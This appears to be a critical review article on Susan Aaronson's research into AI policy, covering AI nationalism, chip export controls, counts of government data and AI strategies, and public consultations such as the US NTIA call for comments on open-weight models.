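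Aaronson had criticized American inconsistency before the reversal, during the first Trump administration, in the title of *America's uneven approach to AI and its consequences* (Aaronson, 2020). *Trump administration's approach to artificial intelligence not smart*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, credits that administration with drafting ethical guidelines and proposing more money for research but calls its approach contradictory. It argues that no country can govern AI without data rules that work with those of other countries.

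She has also proposed using trade agreements against cross-border disinformation. *Could Trade Agreements Help Address the Wicked Problem of Cross-Border Disinformation?* suggests provisions like those that already deal with spam, together with financial and trade sanctions on the people and countries responsible. She concedes that trade agreements cannot reach disinformation produced at home. Disinformation is also harder to police than spam, because officials have to decide what is true rather than check whether the recipient agreed to receive the message. Letting them decide would give governments another reason to block foreign information, which worried Aaronson in 2015.

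### AI nationalism

Aaronson uses "AI nationalism" for policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not the government intends that effect. Policies that only build up domestic AI do not count. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a subsidy for local firms can put foreign ones at a disadvantage.

Aaronson concludes that government schemes to subsidise computing power for AI may distort trade if they exclude foreigners, though governments did not design them for that purpose. Training a large model takes more computing power than most universities and start-ups can afford. The EU is paying for "AI factories", supercomputing centres where firms and researchers can develop large models, but only European entities may use them. Seventeen Chinese city governments promised vouchers that AI start-ups could spend in state-run data centres. An American pilot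 programme offers computing power and data to researchers in the United States, and its planners expected to admit foreigners who work at American institutions.

Local-content rules, which require buyers to choose domestic products, discriminate more openly. In 2022, a Chinese directive known as Document 79 required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress quarterly. Aaronson presents it as retaliation for American restrictions.

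Her list of potentially trade-distorting policies also includes the EU's requirement that developers of high-risk AI disclose where their training data came from. She reasons that most of these developers are American or Chinese, so they could see the rule as discriminatory. But she recommends a similar kind of disclosure in *Data Disquiet*. Because she defines AI nationalism partly by its effects, the term is broad enough to include her own recommendation.

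Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, found that nationalist AI policies "appear to help" countries that already have the largest and most established technology firms. Few others can afford to compete. Saudi Arabia announced $40 billion for AI in 2024, while Britain announced £100 million for research and development. She fears that the leaders will become monopolists with little reason to innovate, and that developing countries will pay them for the AI services needed to export anything. The economic studies she cites have mixed results on whether competition encourages innovation. Some found that competition from Chinese imports made European firms more innovative, while another found that it reduced innovation in the United States.

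She describes her cases as "selective, descriptive and incomplete", and says that most countries have not adopted such policies. Laws and official documents can show whom a programme excludes, what reason a government gives and which exception it might invoke, but not how much the exclusion harms anyone. For instance, an AI factory in Finland would exclude a start-up from Montreal under its rules, but the start-up loses nothing if it would never have gone there. To establish who gains, a researcher would need to compare firms' costs, sales or models before and after a policy, preferably alongside those of similar firms that the policy did not affect. Aaronson cites one study that comes closer to this, a World Bank paper that found that US export controls reduced innovation in both the United States and China.

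Export controls on advanced chips are her strongest example because they are meant to hold another country back. The United States began restricting sales to China in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan later added their own controls. In October 2024, US officials also issued rules against investment in Chinese AI and proposed limits on access to Americans' data. Aaronson could think of no other case in which one country had denied another so many of a product's components. She asks whether this is a "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy, a term the economist Joan Robinson used in the 1930s for policies that benefit one nation at the expense of others.

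US officials reply that the controls target military technology and are not meant to contain China's economic growth. If that is the purpose, the comparison with the 1930s is weak. Governments then were trying to save jobs at home, whereas chip controls, as Aaronson points out, cost American companies sales in one of their main markets. She also accepts that the national security exception may cover the controls, so she mainly objects that they are unwise and inconsistent. She asks why the United States denies chips to authoritarian China but not to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. A defender of the controls would say that the danger depends on whether a government is a military rival, not on whether it holds elections.

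She is also sceptical that the controls work, and compares them to whack-a-mole. She cites scholars who have found export controls often ineffective, and the United States has repeatedly broadened its own since 2022. Yet some of her evidence suggests that the controls have an effect, and they may slow a competitor by raising its costs even if they don't stop it. Chinese cities offered their computing vouchers because data centre costs were rising, and she attributes the rise directly to the controls.

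Aaronson also warns that governments may build too much AI capacity. In 2024 she wrote that they might invest heavily in large language models just before other methods, which need less data or use artificial data, replaced those models. The CV published by George Washington University (2025) lists "AI Overcapacity" among her current research, and her 2026 work with Michael Moreno extends the concern to the goods that AI-enabled factories make. In the steel industry, many governments subsidized their own producers, which left the world with more mills than it needed. A glut of computing power would waste public money but make computing cheaper for the poorer countries that Aaronson expects AI nationalism to leave behind.

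## Her counts of what governments do, and her study of a US consultation

Aaronson chose her cases of AI nationalism to illustrate a problem, but in another group of studies she starts from a set list of governments or programmes and counts how many have done a particular thing, such as publish a strategy or ask citizens for comments. She calls this a landscape analysis, a structured survey of who did what in a policy area.

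### Mapping data governance

Adam Zable, a policy researcher at the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, started the Hub's Global Data Governance Mapping Project. Aaronson and Zable (2023) describe the project and use its data in *Missing Persons*. The Hub's staff developed the project's measure in 2021, and by December 2022 it covered 68 countries and the European Union. Its 26 indicators of how governments handle public, personal and proprietary data fall under six attributes: strategies, laws and regulations, new bodies or officials responsible for data, human rights and ethical guidelines, public consultation, and mechanisms for international cooperation.

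Aaronson and Zable chose six countries from each World Bank region, with a mix of incomes. The Bank has seven regions, so that rule alone would give at most 42 countries, but the sample includes 69 governments. They acknowledge that it does not represent the world. One indicator is whether a government has adopted an AI strategy, and 43 of the 69 had done so by October 2022. This indicator does not measure whether a government funds or follows its strategy.

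Aaronson used a smaller sample of 51 countries and the EU for *A Future Built on Data* (2022), which TRAILS summarises. She found that income, democracy, digital capacity and data governance tend to go together. Rich democracies usually have more officials, courts and technology firms than poor autocracies, so the correlation alone does not establish which of these leads a government to regulate data.

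Ten of the 52 governments had issued a national data strategy. All were high-income except China, and two were authoritarian. Six of the ten (60 percent) wanted a comparative advantage in data-driven industries, and seven (70 percent) wanted to build trust in their policies. With only ten governments, a percentage would have moved by ten points if one government had worded its aims differently. Aaronson also found that very few policymakers saw data as a public good, the idea behind her proposed Wicked Problems Agency.

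### Four evaluations among 814 programmes

In *Building Trust in AI* (2023), Aaronson asked whether governments check if their AI programmes work. She used a website run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, where governments report their AI policies. As of August 2022, 62 nations had reported. She looked for evaluations and asked whether they were useful, credible and independent, and whether the OECD had learned from them. She found that governments had evaluated four of 814 programmes, or 0.49 percent.

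OECD staff who read an early version replied that most of the programmes had started in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too soon to evaluate them. In her answer, published by TRAILS, she said that some had started decades ago and their governments had had years to work out a method. Both statements can be true. If most of the 814 programmes were too young, it would be fairer to calculate the share evaluated using only those old enough to have results. Her conclusion would probably still hold. Even if only one programme in ten were old enough, four evaluations would cover about 5 percent of them.

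Aaronson may have missed some evaluations that exist. Some of the links that governments had given the OECD did not work, and she could find no trace of some public consultations that governments said they had held. She rightly treats these as failures of reporting, but they also make the website a poor place to look for evaluations. An audit office may have reviewed an AI programme as part of a report on a whole ministry, or a ministry may not have published its review. But Aaronson values evaluation partly because it shows citizens that officials are competent and accountable, and an evaluation that nobody can find does not do that.

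She was also surprised that few programmes had words such as "trustworthy", "responsible" or "ethical" in their titles. This is weak evidence, because a programme that tests medical software for errors may do more to earn trust than one with "trustworthy AI" in its name.

### Who had a say in national AI strategies

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from AI and which research it will pay for. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable asked how and when governments consulted citizens about these strategies, what information they provided, whether they tried to reach a broad public, who took part, and whether the comments made any difference. They broke these five questions into 14 indicators, such as whether people could take part offline. They counted a strategy only if it was a single authoritative document, which excluded Colombia. They also contacted officials to fill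 gaps in the public record.

Of the 43 governments with a strategy in October 2022, 18 had tried to engage their citizens and 13 had issued an open invitation to comment. Four showed that comments had helped shape the text: Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay. The study's summary counts all four among the 13, but the study's list of the 13 omits Germany, because the German government consulted organisations and gave the general public no way to comment. The correct figure is three of 13, or four of 18. Germany's place among the four is also an inference. Its strategy summarises the comments at length, which suggests they had some influence, but the government did not say how it used them.

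In Uruguay, an official replied to each of the 28 comments and explained how the government would incorporate it. The government then took the website down while Aaronson and Zable were still doing their research. If they had started a few months later, they might have recorded that Uruguay ignored the public's comments.

Most countries received few responses. France received 2,407 contributions, but Britain had 413 survey responses, Norway 51 and the United States 46. The study describes participants using the economist Mancur Olson's distinction between the organised public, meaning companies, unions, professional bodies and campaign groups, and everyone else. Business and professional associations made up about two thirds of the American respondents, and unaffiliated individuals 9 percent, or about four people, so most of the comments came from groups that the government would have heard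 from anyway. The one change to the text that US officials attributed to the comments was a new goal of expanding public-private engagement.

Aaronson and Zable could not tell whether so few people commented because they weren't interested or because governments had hardly publicised the consultations. The remedy depends on the reason. Advertising can reach people who never heard about a consultation, but Olson argued that most citizens are "rationally ignorant" of public affairs, because one person's view is so unlikely to change the result that learning about the subject isn't worth the time.

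The study also ranks governments on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run consultations. It has five levels:

- **Inform:** the government gives people what they need to understand the issue.
- **Consult:** it asks for their comments.
- **Involve:** it works with them throughout the process.
- **Collaborate:** it develops the policy with them from the start.
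- **Empower:** it leaves the final decision to them.

Aaronson and Zable added two steps between "consult" and "involve", one for governments that acknowledge comments and one for governments that explain what they did with them. No government collaborated with its citizens. Seven of the 18 did not reach even "inform", four of them because they asked for comments only after releasing the finished strategy. Malaysia and Türkiye were among the seven because the researchers could not verify that people had received information beforehand.

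Only Chile reached "involve". It began with a group of experts, published a preliminary outline, held regional round tables and webinars, and then opened a formal consultation. It later reported what it had changed, including new plans to promote the regulation of personal data. Even so, researchers at the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, whom Aaronson and Zable cite, judged the consultations in Chile, Uruguay, Brazil and Colombia inadequate. They found that officials had asked for public input late and had not included women, remote communities or people without internet access. These criticisms apply to two of the four governments that *Missing Persons* credits with listening.

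These figures are from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, and AI strategy was a subject for specialists.

### The US call for comments on open-weight models

Aaronson next looked closely at a single consultation, on the risks and benefits of publishing AI models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and adapt it, and the developer cannot take it back. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president on information policy, to hold the consultation. NTIA (2024) published the call in February, gave people until 27 March to reply, and promised to use the responses in a report to the president.

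Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, calls the resulting dialogue "dysfunctional". The agency asked 52 questions, and most people answered only one or two. The data company Databricks was one of the few to answer them all. After removing duplicates, she counted 326 comments. Individuals sent 241 of them, firms 30, think tanks and research groups 25, non-profits and charities 17, trade associations nine and others four. Of the individuals, 81 (34 percent) were anonymous, and they sent a quarter of all the comments.

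Aaronson concludes that the commenters were not a representative sample and that most had a direct stake in the issue. The first conclusion is sound, since people chose whether to comment. The second is harder to establish because so many gave no name, though some of these mentioned a profession, such as artist or teacher. She also writes that a significant portion "felt they must comment anonymously", but says elsewhere in the paper that she cannot assess why they did so.

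Most of the commenters supported open models. But she cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent didn't know. The question gave arguments for both sides, including the fear that bad actors would build biological weapons, and different wording might have produced different numbers. Still, the gap is too wide to treat the comments as a rough measure of what Americans wanted.

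As far as Aaronson could tell, the agency did little to publicise the call. Its head, Alan Davidson, announced the consultation at a digital rights group's event in December 2023. He also made it the main subject of a speech at a Washington think tank on 21 March, six days before the deadline. She found no evidence of round tables, though she accepts that there may have been some. In its own account, the agency mentions two public events with policy and technology experts.

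She places the agency on the lowest two levels of the IAP2 scale. It informed and consulted its "traditional constituents" but did little to involve, collaborate with or empower anyone else. This description is fair, but it is only a limited criticism, because the agency's job was to advise the president and it had no power to leave the decision to the public. The president had asked for a consultation and a report, and the agency delivered the report nine months after the order. It could still have involved people more in the process.

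### Did the agency ignore what people told it?

Her most serious charge is that the agency did not respond to the comments and included no details of them in its final report. That report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), contradicts her. In it, NTIA puts the number of comments at 332 and describes its findings as based "in large part on this feedback" and on the agency's other outreach. The endnotes quote dozens of comments, with the commenter's name and often a page number.

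Some of these comments bear directly on the report's analysis. The report assesses open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It says commenters generally agreed with this approach and quotes 17 of them in an endnote. Another endnote quotes eight commenters on the idea that openness is a matter of degree. A third covers a disagreement over how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible. The report's own estimate is "months or years".

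Davidson had mentioned marginal risk and degrees of openness in his March speech, as things the agency had learned or heard. Aaronson quotes the passage but calls it the only evidence she could find that the agency considered the feedback. The same ideas were also appearing in academic papers, so the comments may not have been their only source. Still, *Missing Persons* gave Germany credit for a strategy that summarised comments without explaining how they had changed it, and by that standard the American agency deserves credit too.

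A narrower version of her complaint is justified. NTIA's report has no chapter on who responded or how opinion divided. Its endnotes quote companies, research centres, campaign groups and a few named individuals, but no anonymous commenters. An artist who sent an unsigned comment could not learn from the report whether anyone had read it. "Brick wall" is therefore a reasonable description of what most of the individuals, who sent three quarters of the comments, met, but not of the experience of Meta, Mozilla or the US Chamber of Commerce.

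The agency could defend this difference. It needed evidence about weapons, cyberattacks and competition, which a research centre is more likely to have than a member of the public, and a call for comments is not a vote. But a short summary of what the individuals wrote would have taken little work and shown them that somebody had read their comments.

Aaronson tried to ask the agency about the missing summary, but its listed contact stopped replying. Davidson then arranged a discussion with the staff for 4 October 2024, but the agency cancelled it.

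### Assemblies, citizen science and the question of trust

Aaronson does not think more publicity would be enough. A call for comments gives officials a snapshot of opinion from whoever responds, and commenters cannot question one another or look for common ground. She therefore recommends that the US government try other methods.

One is the citizen assembly, in which organisers invite a random sample of the public to hear from experts, then ask for their views after a discussion. Aaronson reports that France, the EU and Taiwan have convened assemblies on AI, and that participants generally come away feeling heard and able to explain the technology. The US government has not tried this, but in 2023 Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, used foundation money to run a national online assembly and pay 40 participants to consider uses of AI such as facial recognition and health records.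 A group of 40 can show how opinions develop as people learn more, but it is too small to estimate national opinion precisely.

Companies have also run such exercises. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways for the public to help govern technology, worked with Anthropic to have a representative group of Americans draft principles for its Claude model. Researchers found that a model trained on the public's principles was less biased than one trained on the company's own, and just as capable. Among Aaronson's examples, this is the clearest case of public input changing an AI system, though a company, which voters cannot remove, decided whether to act on it.

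Her other main suggestion is citizen science, in which members of the public help with research, for example by collecting data. She thinks it makes contributors feel valued, but admits that the data can be inaccurate or unrepresentative and that many people would find it too much work. Her examples from Taiwan and New Zealand fit the label loosely, since in both, people debated policy online, much as they would in an assembly. That is probably more useful than a field experiment for deciding what the rules on open models should be.

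At Aaronson's conference in December 2023, the Hub used an AI tool to look for common ground among attendees on how to govern the data behind generative AI. Attendees reached little consensus on the main question but agreed on several politically feasible ways to reduce the problems.

She supports all these methods because she expects that people who have a say in the rules will trust the government that makes them, and will then be more willing to accept AI. None of her studies measures trust, so they cannot show whether this happens. When Aaronson writes that transparency and participation form a "virtuous circle" with trust in open-source AI, she cites a study of Facebook and political participation and an experiment on trust in government that used hypothetical cases, neither of which is about AI.

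If countries that consult more turned out to have more trusting citizens, the trust might also have led to the consultation. Aaronson and Zable quote the World Bank's view that citizens who do not trust their government are unlikely to take part in a consultation. If people believe nobody read their comments, a consultation could even leave them less trusting than no consultation would, as her own title implies.

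One exercise she describes has much of the design a proper test would need. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries for a weekend of online discussion about bullying and harassment. A matched group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without taking part, so the organisers could separate the effect of the discussion from changes that would have happened anyway. A government could do the same with a draft rule on AI. It would ask both groups how much they trusted the agency before the discussion, right after it, and again once the agency had published the final rule and the participants could see whether it had taken any of their advice.
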